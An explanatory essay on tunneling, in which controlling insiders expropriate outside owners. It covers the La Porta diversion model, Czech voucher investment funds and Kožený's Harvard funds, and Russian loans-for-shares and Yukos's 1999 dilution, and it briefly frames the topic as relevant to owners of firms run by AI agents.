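# Tunneling and insider expropriation: when controlling insiders took almost everything, and what that implies for firms run by AI agents

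## What tunneling is and how an insider decides how much to take

Tunneling is the transfer of a company's assets and profits to the people who control it, at the expense of its other owners. Economists took the word from the Czech Republic, where people used it in the 1990s to describe emptying newly privatized firms, as if through a tunnel. It ranges from padded salaries to theft, and much of it is legal. In most markets, outside shareholders lose a fraction of what their shares would otherwise be worth, but in some episodes, especially after the post-Soviet privatizations, they lost almost everything.

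Those episodes are also relevant to firms run by AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision. In such a firm, the agents make most operating decisions on behalf of human owners. The owners keep a claim on the profits but give up most of their say in how the firm earns them. This puts them in roughly the position of a small shareholder in a Russian oil company in 1996. Whether they risk losses on the same scale depends on why some insiders took nearly everything while most took far less. The explanation starts with how an insider decides how much to take.

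### Owners and insiders

A share usually carries two kinds of rights. Cash-flow rights give the holder a fraction of the firm's profits, and control rights, mostly votes, give the holder power over what the firm does. *Investor Protection and Corporate Valuation* (La Porta, Lopez-de-Silanes and colleagues, 2002) lists the usual ways to hold more control rights than cash-flow rights: shares with extra votes, control of the board, and pyramids, in which one company owns the next. If a family owns 51 percent of company A, and A owns 51 percent of company B, the family controls both companies but has a claim on only 51 percent of 51 percent, or about 26 percent, of B's profits. If B in turn owns 51 percent of a third company, the family controls that company too, with a claim on about 13 percent of its profits.

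A controlling insider is a manager or shareholder who decides what a firm does, however much of it he owns. Outside owners are shareholders who have a claim on the profits but no say in the decisions. Agency loss is the value owners lose when the people acting for them pursue other ends. In the textbook version of this problem, the owners are scattered shareholders and the people acting for them are salaried managers. La Porta and his co-authors point out that in most countries the large listed firms have a controlling shareholder, often a founding family, so the main danger to a small investor comes from that shareholder.

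Tunneling is only part of agency loss. *Tunnelling* (Johnson, La Porta and colleagues, 2000) uses the term narrowly, for cases in which a controlling shareholder, usually also a top manager, takes the company's resources for himself. It excludes incompetence, jobs for relatives, investing too much or too little, and resisting a takeover that would have raised the firm's value. The distinction is useful because mismanagement and theft can look much alike to a shareholder reading the accounts, but only theft leaves someone else with the money. *Unbundling and Measuring Tunneling* (Atanasov, Black and Ciccotello, 2014) widens the definition to include managers who extract wealth from shareholders without being large shareholders themselves. The wider definition seems better here, since control is what makes tunneling possible and an insider who owns little of the firm has more to gain from it.

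### Four ways to move value

Johnson and his co-authors distinguish two forms of tunneling. In the first, the insider moves resources out of the firm, for example through self-dealing contracts, transfer pricing or asset sales. In the second, he leaves the resources in the firm and increases his own share of it, and the most common way to do this is dilution.

Self-dealing is a transaction between a firm and its own insider, or a company he owns, on terms that favour him. In *The law and economics of self-dealing*, Djankov, La Porta and colleagues (2008) asked lawyers around the world how their local law would treat a hypothetical deal. A Mr. James owns 60 percent of Buyer, a listed food manufacturer, and 90 percent of Seller, a chain of hardware stores that has closed many branches and has idle trucks. He proposes that Buyer purchase the trucks for cash equal to a tenth of Buyer's assets.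 For every $100 that Buyer overpays, his stake in Buyer loses $60 and his stake in Seller gains $90, so he is $30 richer. Buyer's other shareholders lose $40, and Seller's other shareholders gain $10. Buyer might well have a use for more trucks, so no country in the survey found it practical to ban such deals outright.

Transfer pricing shifts profit to an insider's company through the firm's routine sales and purchases. The firm sells to that company below the market price or buys from it above the market price. Suppose a firm makes a product for $80 and could sell it for $100. Its controlling insider, who owns 30 percent of the firm, has it sell every unit for $82 to a trading company he wholly owns, which resells it for $100. The factory runs exactly as before, but the firm's profit per unit drops from $20 to $2, so the outside owners lose nine-tenths of their profits. The insider loses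 his 30 percent share of the missing $18, which is $5.40, but collects the whole $18 through the trading company.

Johnson and his colleagues describe a real dispute of this kind at Marcilli, an Italian machinery maker. Sarcem, a Swiss firm in the same trade, owned 51 percent. The two men who owned the rest complained that Sarcem let Marcilli export only through Sarcem, resold its machines at too high a markup, overcharged it for services such as places at trade fairs, and paid late. An Italian court declined to send in an investigator.

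In a tunneling asset sale, an insider buys something that produces the firm's profit for less than it is worth. Suppose a firm owns ten plants worth $10 million each, and an insider with 30 percent of the shares has his private company buy one for $2 million. The firm loses $8 million. His shares bear $2.4 million of that loss, but his private company gains $8 million, so he ends up $5.6 million ahead and the outside owners $5.6 million behind. An insider can scale back or stop a transfer-pricing scheme next year, but when a plant is sold cheaply, the firm loses all of that plant's future profits. Atanasov and colleagues compare the firm to a grove of apple trees that grow better together than apart. Underpricing the output is like stealing some of this year's apples, while underpricing a plant is like stealing a tree, which may leave the others less fruitful. An insider can also gain by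 having the firm overpay for something he wants to get rid of.

Dilution transfers ownership of the firm to the insider. The firm issues new shares cheaply to the insider, which shrinks everyone else's fraction of the firm. Suppose a firm worth $1,000 has 100 shares, of which the insider owns 51 and outsiders own 49, worth $490. The firm then sells the insider 900 new shares at ten cents each. It is now worth $1,090, including the $90 the insider paid, and has 1,000 shares. The outsiders' 49 shares are worth $53, so they have lost 89 percent of the value of their holding even though no asset has left the firm.

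Dilution is unusual because the other three methods all leave signs in the business or its accounts, if an outsider knows where to look. Atanasov and his co-authors explain that steady underpricing lowers profits and share price together, so the ratio between the two looks normal, but the return on assets looks poor compared with competitors'. An oil company that sells through an insider's intermediary will show too little revenue per barrel. After an asset sale, the remaining plants may earn an ordinary return. An insider can also combine methods. At Gazprom, the Russian gas company, Atanasov and his colleagues found insiders selling gas cheaply to intermediaries they controlled, transferring gas fields and pipelines to related parties at low prices, having the company buy television stations and newspapers, and selling themselves its shares at a discount.

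### How much he takes

If an insider can do all this, why does he ever stop? La Porta and his co-authors answer with a small model. Let V be the value of the firm's profits before anyone takes anything, α the insider's cash-flow rights, and s the diversion rate, the fraction of V that he takes. Diversion is costly. He has to set up intermediary companies, pay for advice and run legal risks, and in the model these costs fall on him. They rise faster and faster as he takes more, and they are higher where the law protects shareholders better. The general model leaves the exact shape of the cost open. In the quadratic version, which the paper uses as a special case, the cost is (k/2)s²V, where k stands for the obstacles that law and scrutiny put in his way. He then chooses s to maximize

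α(1 − s)V + sV − (k/2)s²V.

The first term is his share of the profits that he leaves in the firm, the second is what he takes, and the third is what the taking costs him. Consider one more dollar. If he takes it, he gains a dollar and gives up α of a dollar in dividends, a net gain of 1 − α. The extra cost of taking it is ks. He goes on until the two are equal, which gives

s = (1 − α)/k.

The formula no longer contains V, so insiders who face the same obstacles take the same fraction of a large firm as of a small one. The published model sets no upper limit on s, but an insider cannot divert more than all the profits, so s is 1 whenever the formula gives a larger number.

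Here are three cases for a firm worth 100. The values of k are chosen for illustration, since nobody observes k directly.

| Insider's share (α) | Obstacles (k) | Diversion rate (s) | Outside owners lose | Insider gains, net | Wasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 10% | 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 50% | 25 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 100% | 90 | 45 | 45 |

In the top row, the outside owners hold half the firm and lose a tenth of their half. In the bottom row, they hold nine-tenths of the firm and lose all of it. The insider in the bottom row loses 45 percent of the firm's value in the process of extracting the rest, but he still gains, because otherwise he would collect only a tenth of the dividends. An insider takes everything whenever k is no greater than 1 − α.

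A loss counts as near-total here when it reaches about nine-tenths of what the outside owners' stake was worth before. An insider with half the shares will inflict such a loss only if k is below roughly 0.56, while an insider with a tenth of the shares will do so even if k is as high as 1. A larger stake therefore restrains the insider, and it reduces diversion more where the law is weaker. Raising his share from a tenth to a half cuts diversion from 18 percent to 10 percent when k is 5, and from 90 percent to 50 percent when k is 1.

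Djankov and his colleagues built an index of part of k from the hurdles Mr. James would face in selling his overpriced trucks to the company: whether shareholders with no interest in the deal must approve it, what he and the company must disclose, whether an independent expert must review the terms, and how easily a minority shareholder can sue, obtain documents and have the sale undone. In the United States, as Open Casebook notes, a public company must report every self-dealing transaction above $120,000 in its annual report, and an insider who fails to disclose one risks an enforcement action by the securities regulator. Press attention, foreign shareholders and a listing on an international exchange can raise k even where local law is weak.

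The evidence supports the direction of the model's predictions better than it supports any particular number. La Porta and his colleagues tested the predictions on 539 large firms in 27 wealthy economies. They found that Tobin's q, the ratio of a firm's market value to the book value of its assets, was higher where the law protected shareholders better and where the controlling shareholder had larger cash-flow rights. But they describe their measures of k as rough, and countries with different company law differ in many other ways. Bulgaria allows a before-and-after comparison because it changed its law in 2002 to limit dilution and freezeouts, in which a controlling shareholder forces the minority to sell. *How Does Law Affect Finance?*, by Atanasov, Ciccotello and Gyoshev, reports that minority shareholders suffered severe dilution before the change and took part equally in new share issues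 after it, and that freezeout prices, measured as ratios, quadrupled.

Two simplifications matter for the extreme cases. The first is that a single k stands for every method of tunneling. Atanasov, Black and Ciccotello criticize the whole theoretical literature for this. If a country polices asset sales strictly but not share issues, an insider there will issue shares, so the relevant k is the one for the easiest method.

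The model's other simplification is that it takes α as given. Real founders choose how much of a firm to sell, and buyers who expect to be robbed will pay very little. The combination in the bottom row of the table, a small insider stake and weak law, should therefore be rare among firms that raised their money from willing investors, because few would have bought the other 90 percent. Outside owners are more likely to end up in such a firm because a government gave them the shares, the law stopped working after they paid, or the insider deceived them about what they were buying.

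### The controller's dilemma

The model has one period and one decision. In *Russian Privatization and Corporate Governance* (2000), Bernard Black, Reinier Kraakman and Anna Tarassova consider a broader choice facing insiders in Russia, which they call the controller's dilemma. The insider can try to make the firm more valuable and share the proceeds, or he can strip it of its assets. They name seven factors that affect his choice: the firm's profitability, the business climate, the state of the capital markets, the gap between control and cash-flow rights, and the insider's time horizon, skill and morals.

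The gap between control and cash-flow rights is the model's 1 − α under another name, and morals can be read as part of k, a cost that the insider imposes on himself. The remaining five are not in the formula because they concern what the firm would earn him later if he left it intact. In an invented example, a firm earns $10 million a year, and the insider could sell its equipment and keep the $40 million. Ignoring interest and the cost of the theft, an insider who owns 20 percent would get $2 million a year from honest management and need twenty years to match the $40 million. One who owns 60 percent would need a little under seven. An owner with 60 percent who expects to keep control for decades will probably run the business. If he expects the next government to take it from him within three years, he will strip it despite his large stake.

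The business climate affects the decision in the same way. Heavy taxes, bribes and protection money shrink the $10 million but have little effect on the $40 million. Unprofitability also shrinks the $10 million, and a factory that loses money every year is worth more to its insider in pieces. Skill matters because a manager who rose under central planning may know very well where the equipment could go but not how to raise profits. Capital markets matter if he hopes to sell shares one day, since a reputation for theft will lower the price he gets. If no such market exists, or he never expects to use it, a good reputation among investors is worth nothing to him.

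These factors tend to go together. A country with weak courts is likely to also have arbitrary taxes, insecure property and a weak stock market, so an insider there loses little by stealing and gains little by being honest. The one-period formula accounts only for the first effect.

### A loss compared with what?

The percentage that outside owners lost can be measured against at least three baselines. The first is the last market price, which is the easiest to find. The second is honest value, which is what the shares would have been worth in the same firm and country if the insider had taken nothing. The third is the value of a similar firm in a better-governed country. A claim that outside owners lost 90 percent therefore has to state which baseline it uses.

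Outside owners' losses can look very different depending on whether they are measured from the market price or from honest value. Suppose a share has an honest value of $100, but investors expect the insider to take nearly everything and will pay only $5. If the insider then forces the outside owners to sell at $4, they lose 20 percent of the last market price but 96 percent of honest value. Atanasov and his colleagues make the same point about freezeouts. The buyer can pay the full market price and still pay far less than the shares are intrinsically worth, because the market price already reflects the fear of tunneling.

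A German case shows how hard it is to measure how much an insider took, even in a rich country with a working stock market. Johnson and colleagues recount that Volkswagen, which held 75 percent of Audi, bought out a small shareholder at 145 marks a share, based on a valuation Volkswagen itself had supplied. Two weeks later it paid a bank 220 marks a share for a 14 percent stake. The small shareholder's loss therefore ranges from nothing, by Volkswagen's valuation, to a third, by the bank's price. But a 14 percent block may be worth more per share than a small holding, so 220 marks may overstate what his shares should have brought.

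Honest value is the right standard for measuring what an insider took, but nobody can observe it, so every estimate rests on guesses about what the firm would have earned without the theft. Comparing the firm with similar firms in a better-governed country is easier because those firms have market prices, but it also attributes to the insider losses he didn't cause. An oil company in Siberia would be worth less than one in Texas even if honestly run, because of taxes, transport costs and the risk that the state takes it back. Who bore the loss is a separate question. Fear of theft lowers the share price, and that loss falls on whoever held the shares from the beginning. Someone who later bought at $5, knowing the risk, can lose only $5.

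When investors expect some theft, the market price is already below what the firm would be worth under honest insiders. A loss measured from that price therefore understates the damage, and if it is near-total, the loss measured from the honest value is near-total too. False accounts instead raise the price above anything the firm could have been worth under honest insiders, so part of what shareholders lose when the fraud is exposed is value that never existed and that insiders could not have taken.

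## The Czech investment funds of the 1990s

In the early 1990s, the Czech government made millions of citizens outside owners by giving them shares in state companies almost free. *Institutional Investors in the Czech Voucher Privatisation* (Šuterová, 2020) reports that almost half of all state-owned enterprises were transferred within two years. Investment funds came to control much of this property, and some of their managers looted it, the practice that gave tunneling, or *tunelování*, its name.

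### From vouchers to fund shares

Under voucher privatization, citizens bid for shares in state companies with points instead of money. *Investment Privatization Funds, Banks and Corporate Governance* (Fitzsimmons, 2002) describes most of this process. A citizen first paid about $34 for a booklet of 1,000 points, which he could exchange for shares but not for cash. He then either bid himself or entrusted his points to a fund. The bidding ran over several rounds, and the state set a price in points for each company's shares and adjusted it to demand. Finally, the winning bidders received their shares, and each fund issued its own shares to the people who had given it their points.

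The first wave of bidding lasted from February to December 1992, when the country was still Czechoslovakia, and covered 1,491 companies. A second wave, for 861 Czech companies, began in 1994. More than six million Czechs took part in the program, but few knew how to value a steelworks or a brewery. The funds offered to do it for them. Interest was weak at first, but after an aggressive advertising campaign led by a start-up called Harvard Capital and Consulting, the funds collected about 72 percent of the points in the first wave. They collected 63.5 percent in the second.

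Although 429 funds competed in the first wave, ten management companies received 67 percent of the points that people gave to funds, or almost half of all the points in the country. A typical participant therefore owned a small part of a fund that owned small parts of many companies, and had no practical say in the fund or the companies.

### What the manager earned

A fund's manager was usually a separate company that worked under contract and could own little or none of the fund. Czech law limited the manager's fee to 2 percent of the fund's value and barred the funds of any one management company from together holding more than 20 percent of a firm. The government wanted the funds to turn the firms around, but these two rules left their managers with almost no reason to try.

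In *Voucher Privatization with Investment Funds*, Ellerman (1998) considers a fund that owns 30 percent of a firm and pays its manager a 3 percent annual fee. If the manager makes the firm $100 more valuable, the fund gains $30 and the manager gets 90 cents. Under the Czech limits he would get only 40 cents. A lasting improvement would raise his fee every year, but even over ten years he would earn just $4, from which he would have to cover the cost of the work.

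Now suppose he persuades the firm to overpay a company of his own by $100. He gains $100 and gives up the same $4 in future fees. In the model of the previous section, his α is about 0.04, so he would take everything he could reach whenever k, the strength of the obstacles in his way, was 0.96 or less. At a k of 0.96, a controlling shareholder who owned half the firm would divert only about 52 percent of its value.

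A 20 percent stake did not give a fund control of a firm, which hampered honest fund managers more than dishonest ones. Restructuring a socialist factory took years of pressure on its management, while a crooked contract needed only the agreement of the factory's managers, who could be offered a share. Ellerman adds that fund managers collected fees for sitting on the boards of scores of companies. If they had sold a firm to a serious industrial investor, they would have lost those seats and perhaps exposed their side deals. The funds also had no money to invest, since they had acquired their shares with vouchers, and their founders wanted to recoup what they had spent on advertising.

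Ellerman argues from incentives and offers no statistics on how the funds behaved. Fitzsimmons, who reviewed the empirical studies, concludes that funds sponsored by banks had a positive influence on the firms they held, partly because banks could get those firms scarce capital. A bank that has lent to a firm also has a reason to keep it solvent. Of the five largest funds in the first wave, all but Harvard had a bank or an insurer behind them.

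### The usual methods

*Coase versus the Coasians* (Glaeser, Johnson and Shleifer, 2001) describes a typical scheme. The managers of a fund and the managers of a firm it partly owned set up a new company together, sometimes offshore. The fund then sold its shares in the firm to that company for less than the market price. If the shares were worth $10 million and the new company paid $4 million, the fund's investors would lose $6 million, which the two sets of managers could divide. The fund manager's fee would fall by only $120,000 a year.

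The new company could then tunnel the firm itself through cheap asset sales or transfer pricing, which also hurt the firm's other shareholders. Fund managers also had firms sign overpriced contracts with companies connected to the managers. They could also turn the fund into an ordinary company, so that the rules for funds no longer applied to it.

Czech law made all this easy to hide. Investors could trade large blocks of shares off the stock exchange at any price, and buyers could keep their names secret. A buyer who gained control did not have to offer to buy out the remaining shareholders, and the firm did not have to report its dealings with him, except perhaps in its annual report months later. Minority shareholders who found out could seldom go to court, and holders of 51 percent of the votes could choose every shareholder-elected director.

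### Viktor Kožený's Harvard funds

The businessman Viktor Kožený named his firm, Harvard Capital and Consulting, after the university, which had no part in the venture. His advertisements guaranteed people many times what they had paid for their voucher booklets. According to Synovitz (2000), in *East/West*, about 800,000 small investors put their vouchers into his funds.

Kožený later converted the funds into an industrial holding company. The funds had been subject to the 20 percent limit and had to keep their assets with a custodian bank. Neither rule applied to the holding company, although it had the same shareholders and they knew no more than before about what it owned. Assets were then moved to offshore companies, where Czech courts could not easily reach them.

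Synovitz reports that Kožený made hundreds of millions of dollars at these investors' expense by exploiting gaps in the privatization laws. Every $100 million comes to $125 per investor, nearly four times the price of a booklet, so an investor could lose far more than he had paid. The true value of his shares is unknown. The Czech companies in the two waves had a book value of about 350 billion crowns, or a little under 58,000 crowns for each participant, but book values from a planned economy are a poor guide to what a buyer would have paid.

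A Czech court later convicted Kožený of fraud in his absence, but the investors' claims took far longer to settle. The holding company went into liquidation in August 1997. A liquidator who took office in November 2000 was still at work almost fifteen years later, when a man who had owned his shares since the voucher days asked a court to appoint two more. In the meantime, the holding company had prepared to sue the Czech state for tens of billions of crowns, according to Lidové noviny's *Harvardské fondy žalují stát* (2007). Its managers blamed slow police and courts for the unfinished liquidation. A small Czech exchange suspended trading in the shares (RM-SYSTÉM, *Rozhodnutí ředitele č. 6/2016*, 2016) and later extended the suspension (RM-SYSTÉM, *Rozhodnutí ředitele č. 9/2017*, 2017).

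Harvardský průmyslový holding (2018) was still in liquidation when it called its shareholders to a meeting in Prague that July, 21 years after the liquidation began. The investors' final losses depend on what the liquidators pay them, and a payment so late is worth much less than the same sum in 1997.

Kožený's Czech record seems to have done little to stop him from raising money again, although a bad reputation is supposed to make that harder for an insider. Around 1996 he persuaded a group of wealthy Americans to buy privatization vouchers in Azerbaijan, which they hoped to exchange for a stake in the state oil company. They spent more than $450 million. The Azerbaijani president then announced that the oil company would not accept vouchers, and one American fund sued Kožený for $126 million, alleging fraud. Kožený replied that the investors had known the risks and that he stood to lose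 more than anyone.

### C.S. Fondy

The looting of C.S. Fondy in 1997 was quicker and cruder. Its managers sold the funds' securities for cash, the management company changed owners, and the cash went abroad. Selling the securities made the money easier to remove, because shares are recorded in a register where a court can freeze them, while cash can leave the country in a day. The change of owner also made it harder to establish who had planned the theft, since the people who raised the cash were not the people who sent it abroad.

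A fund is easier to empty than a factory. A thief who strips a factory has to find buyers for used machinery and usually gets much less than it was worth to the business, while a fund's liquid securities sell for close to their market price. A manager who earned only a 2 percent annual fee would need fifty years to make as much as the fund was worth, even if its value never fell, so one who expected to control the fund for only a few months had little to lose by taking everything.

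The custodian bank was the natural place to stop such a theft. Czech law required funds to have one but did not require it to check whether a transaction was lawful. In Poland, the custodian had to refuse any instruction that broke the law or the fund's own rules, and it could not be a founder of the company that managed the fund.

### How many funds were looted?

After such scandals, many Czechs came to believe that all the funds had been tunneled. Šuterová tested this belief with the capital asset pricing model, a standard way of comparing an investment's returns with those of the whole market. For each fund she estimated

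fund return − interest rate = a + b × (market return − interest rate) + error.

Here b measures how strongly the fund moves with the market, and a is the average return that the market's movements do not explain. A fund that held a cross-section of the market would have b = 1 and a = 0. If its manager steadily drained it and investors noticed as he did so, its price would lag behind the market and a would be negative.

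Šuterová had daily prices for 149 funds between October 1993 and the end of 1999, and used an index of shares on the Prague exchange as the market. For most funds, b was not significantly different from 1, and their prices behaved as the model predicts. Partway through the period, the prices of two C.S. funds became much more heavily discounted and twice as volatile. She concludes that tunneling was the exception and that the funds as a group did no worse than the market.

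Her results count against the claim that every fund was emptied, but they are weak evidence that tunneling was rare. Her sample includes 27 funds, 18 percent of the total, whose managers were caught in fraud. Only 40 percent of those funds violated the model's assumptions, compared with 15 percent of the others, so about 16 of the 27 looked normal by this measure.

One reason is that daily prices are noisy. Suppose a manager drains half of a fund's value evenly over 1,500 trading days. This lowers its return by about 0.046 percentage points a day. If the price also swings by 2 percent a day for reasons unrelated to the market, chance alone will typically shift the estimate of a by about 0.05 percentage points. The daily loss from the theft would be too small to distinguish from chance.

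Comparing the funds with a market index also misses what insiders took from the companies themselves. The index is the right benchmark for Šuterová's question, which is whether investors would have done better by holding shares in the companies directly. But when a fund manager and a factory manager robbed the factory together, its share price fell, which pulled down both the fund and the index. If every company had lost half its value this way, the comparison would have shown none of that loss.

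Theft that investors already expected in 1993 does not show up either, because the first prices in her data would reflect it and later returns could be ordinary. Finally, some funds never traded publicly and others disappeared in mergers, so Šuterová has no prices for most of the 479 Czech funds she counts. A fund that left the market because someone had looted it would be missing from the test.

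### Poland's stricter rules

Poland left communism at about the same time and with many of the same problems, including slow courts, so Glaeser and his co-authors compare the two countries to judge how much the Czech rules mattered. Their company laws were fairly similar. On a six-point index of shareholder rights, Poland scored 3, the average for a worldwide sample, and the Czech Republic scored 2. Poland scored higher because minority shareholders in Poland with a fifth of the shares could elect a director.

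Their securities laws differed much more. Václav Klaus, the Czech finance minister and later prime minister, said that reformers only had to "apply the economic philosophy of the University of Chicago", and his government regulated lightly.

| Rule in the early 1990s | Poland | Czech Republic |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | Independent securities commission | An office in the Finance Ministry |
| Prospectus before public trading | Required | Not required |
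| Financial reports | Monthly, quarterly, half-yearly and annual | Annual |
| Disclosure of large shareholdings | From 10 percent | None |
| Offer to other shareholders on passing 50 percent | Required | Not required |
| Trading away from the exchange | Forbidden | Allowed |

The Polish commission could also punish brokers and other intermediaries without going to court first. A broker who objected had to appeal, so court delays hurt the broker instead of the regulator. When a large bank's brokerage favoured insiders in the 1994 sale of the bank's own shares, the commission revoked the brokerage's licence over the Finance Ministry's objections. In the Czech Republic, the Finance Ministry was the regulator.

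At the end of 1994, shares on the Czech market were worth $5.9 billion, about twice as much as those on the Polish market. By the end of 1998, the Polish market had grown to $20.5 billion and the Czech market to only $12.0 billion. Between 1991 and 1998, 136 private Polish companies held initial public offerings, and another 50 did so as part of privatization. No Czech company held either kind of offering on the Prague exchange.

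This comparison cannot isolate the effect of securities law. Vouchers put more than 1,500 Czech companies on the exchange, including many that no investor would have chosen to list, so some decline was likely however honest the insiders were. Even in 1998, the Czech market was worth 24 percent of GDP, compared with 14 percent in Poland. Poland sold many of its companies for cash, to buyers who could examine them first and refuse. The figures also measure how well the markets raised money, and theft is only one influence on that. Still, the absence of any new Czech share offerings is hard to explain without theft, because investors who had just watched others being robbed would have offered an honest entrepreneur a poor price.

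The Czech government began to tighten its rules in 1996. It required large shareholders to disclose their stakes, restricted trading away from the exchange, regulated the funds more closely and, in April 1998, set up an independent securities commission. Most of the turning points in Šuterová's fund prices fall in that year. Afterwards the funds generally did better relative to the market and their prices fluctuated less, as one would expect if investors feared theft less. But by the end of 1998 the main market of the Prague exchange had shrunk from 62 companies to ten in three years.

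## Russia's oil companies after the loans-for-shares sales

Russia also used vouchers, but factory managers gained the most power there, rather than investment fund managers. Alongside the voucher auctions of 1992 to 1994, the government let each company's managers and workers acquire a large block of its shares on easy terms. Black, Kraakman and Tarassova, in *Russian Privatization and Corporate Governance*, call the auctions "moderately honest" but say they left the managers in control. According to Fox and Heller's *Corporate Governance Lessons from Russian Enterprise Fiascoes*, the whole Russian stock market was worth less than $12 billion at the auction prices. The state still held large stakes in the biggest oil and metals companies, and in 1995 it began to part with them through the loans-for-shares sales.

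### Loans for shares

The government was short of money that year, and a group of bankers offered to lend it some against its shares in the country's best companies. An auction would decide which bank made each loan. The winner would hold the shares as collateral, vote them, and be free to sell them if the government failed to repay. The government did not repay, and the banks sold the shares to companies connected with themselves. In effect, each bank had bought a controlling stake for the amount of its loan.

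The loans were small because the banks that ran the auctions also bid in them. Uneximbank, controlled by Vladimir Potanin, ran the auction for Norilsk Nickel, one of the world's largest nickel producers. A rival bid $355 million but was disqualified, and Uneximbank won by lending the government $170.1 million, less than half as much. An open contest might have brought more than either bid.

The Norilsk bids and most of the figures below on share issues, Sibneft and the value of the market come from a 1999 draft of the article by Black and his co-authors. The version published in 2000 repeats the central figures on Yukos's revenue. Black and his co-authors had supported mass privatization and come to regret it, and one of them, Kraakman, was later a witness for the Russian state in an arbitration over Yukos. Their claims of wrongdoing by named people are allegations, not court findings.

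The loss from the cheap sales fell on the state and not on a company's other shareholders, so the sales were not themselves tunneling. The price an insider paid for his stake is also not part of the formula for how much he takes. But the auctions determined who got control and how long he could expect to keep it. Black and his co-authors say that the winners had made their first fortunes by getting favourable deals from the government or stealing from it. Stripping the company was the easier choice in the controller's dilemma they now faced, because they were practised at it and could put the proceeds abroad, beyond the reach of a future government.

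The oil companies' new owners had good reason to worry about a future government. In the months before the 1996 presidential election, polls showed Boris Yeltsin behind the communist leader Gennady Zyuganov, who had said he would reverse privatizations. Yeltsin won, but any later government could still attack the auctions as crooked.

Mikhail Khodorkovsky, whose Bank Menatep acquired the oil company Yukos in 1995, later conceded that the price was low, about $400 million by his account, but said he had also taken on $3 billion of the company's debt.

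### Yukos's missing revenue

Yukos was a holding company with controlling stakes in the subsidiaries that pumped its oil. Its financial statements for 1996 show revenue of $8.60 a barrel. Black and his co-authors estimated that it should have been about $12.40, and concluded that Khodorkovsky skimmed the missing $3.80, or 31 percent of the expected revenue.

Shareholders can lose far more than 31 percent this way, because they own only what remains after costs. The costs in this table are illustrative and include wages, transport, taxes and upkeep.

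| Costs per barrel | Profit on revenue of $12.40 | Profit on revenue of $8.60 | Share of profit lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5.00 | $7.40 | $3.60 | 51% |
| $8.60 | $3.80 | $0 | 100% |
| $11.00 | $1.40 | −$2.40 | 271% |

The bottom row goes beyond the simple model of diversion, in which an insider can take at most all the profits. In a real company, insiders can take more than the profits for a while if the company stops paying its bills. Black and his co-authors say that Yukos left its workers unpaid, defaulted on taxes and did not reinvest in its oil fields. The unpaid wages and taxes passed part of the cost to the workers and the state. Neglecting the oil fields reduced what the company could earn later, which also hurt its shareholders.

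The estimate depends on Yukos's accounts, and Fox and Heller warn that most Russian income statements of the time were fictional. Managers hid income from tax collectors and organized crime as well as from shareholders. Many companies owed so much in back taxes that the state could seize any income they reported. Low reported revenue could therefore have been tax evasion that benefited every shareholder, but only if the hidden money came back to the company as investment or went to all its owners as dividends. The neglected oil fields, and the collapse in the value of minority shares that Black and his co-authors describe, suggest that most of it did neither.

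The $12.40 figure is also uncertain because it depends on how much oil Yukos exported and how much it sold at lower prices in Russia. If the right figure was $11, the missing revenue was only $2.40 a barrel. But shareholders would still have lost the entire profit if costs were $8.60 a barrel or more, because the reported revenue of $8.60 would have left no profit.

Khodorkovsky and his associates came to own more than 70 percent of Yukos, which should have restrained them from taking its value for themselves. In the model, an owner with 70 percent takes nine-tenths of a firm's value only if k, the strength of the obstacles to taking it, is no more than about 0.33. The group had more incentive to take from Yukos's subsidiaries, because it had a smaller share in their profits. If Yukos owned 51 percent of a subsidiary, the group was entitled to 70 percent of 51 percent of its profits, or about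 36 percent. An owner with 36 percent takes nine-tenths whenever k is no more than about 0.71, so obstacles strong enough to protect Yukos's own shareholders might not have protected the other shareholders in its subsidiaries.

### The 1999 share issues

In 1999, Yukos's production subsidiaries simultaneously proposed to issue new shares to offshore companies, sell their oil under a long-term contract for about $1.30 a barrel, and transfer assets to other companies. The 1999 draft puts the new shares at 194 to 243 percent of the number already outstanding, and their price at 1 percent or less of their true value.

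The effect of the share issues can be calculated separately. If a company issues n new shares for every old one, at a fraction p of their true value, each old share keeps

(1 + np) / (1 + n)

of what it was worth. The numerator is the value of the company after the buyers have paid, as a multiple of its old value, and the denominator is the number of shares, as a multiple of the old number. With n at 2.43 and p at 0.01, an old share keeps 30 percent of its value. With n at 1.94 it keeps 35 percent.

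These results depend very little on the true value of the shares. If the buyers had paid 10 percent of true value instead of 1 percent, an old share would still have kept only 36 percent of its value in the larger issue. Oil prices, taxes and the rouble affect the value of the whole company, but not how much an issue on given terms reduces an old share's part of that value. This makes the share issues better evidence of expropriation than almost any figure based on market prices.

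Dilution alone did not bring the loss to nine-tenths. With new shares sold at 1 percent of their true value, that would have required ten new shares for every old one. The oil contract and the asset transfers caused the rest of the loss. If they removed two-thirds of a subsidiary's value, an old share that had kept 30 percent of its value after the dilution would end up with 10 percent, or with 3 percent if they removed nine-tenths. A price of $1.30 was about a tenth of what Black and his co-authors thought Yukos should have received for a barrel in 1996. Oil was cheaper in early 1999, but a producer with costs above $1.30 a barrel would earn no profit under such a contract, whatever the world price.

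Using all three methods also protected the insiders if any one method failed. If a court cancelled the contract, the new shares would still carry a majority of the votes, and even if it cancelled those shares, the assets would already be in another company. The same measures could also hurt lenders. In 1997 and 1998, Khodorkovsky had repeatedly pledged shares in Yukos and its subsidiaries as collateral for loans from Western banks. A bank that seized its collateral in a subsidiary would now hold a much smaller stake in a much poorer company.

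### How outside owners lost their vote

Shareholders had to approve the new shares, so the insiders had to get past the outside owners' votes. *The Corporate Governance Role of the Media* (Dyck, Volchkova and Zingales, 2006) reports that Tomskneft, a Yukos subsidiary, announced on the day of its shareholder meeting that it had moved the meeting to a distant place that shareholders could not reach in time. The few present approved the new shares. The 1999 draft adds that a judge barred outside shareholders from voting, on the ground that they were acting in concert, and that armed guards turned many of them away from the meetings.

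Djankov and his colleagues counted a rule requiring shareholder approval as one of the hurdles in their index of protection against self-dealing. Tomskneft held such a vote, so a lawyer reading the minutes might have found nothing wrong. Dyck and colleagues use the case to show why an action that devastates outside investors need not break any Russian law. They add that outsiders could not expect much help from the courts, because judges were easy to corrupt.

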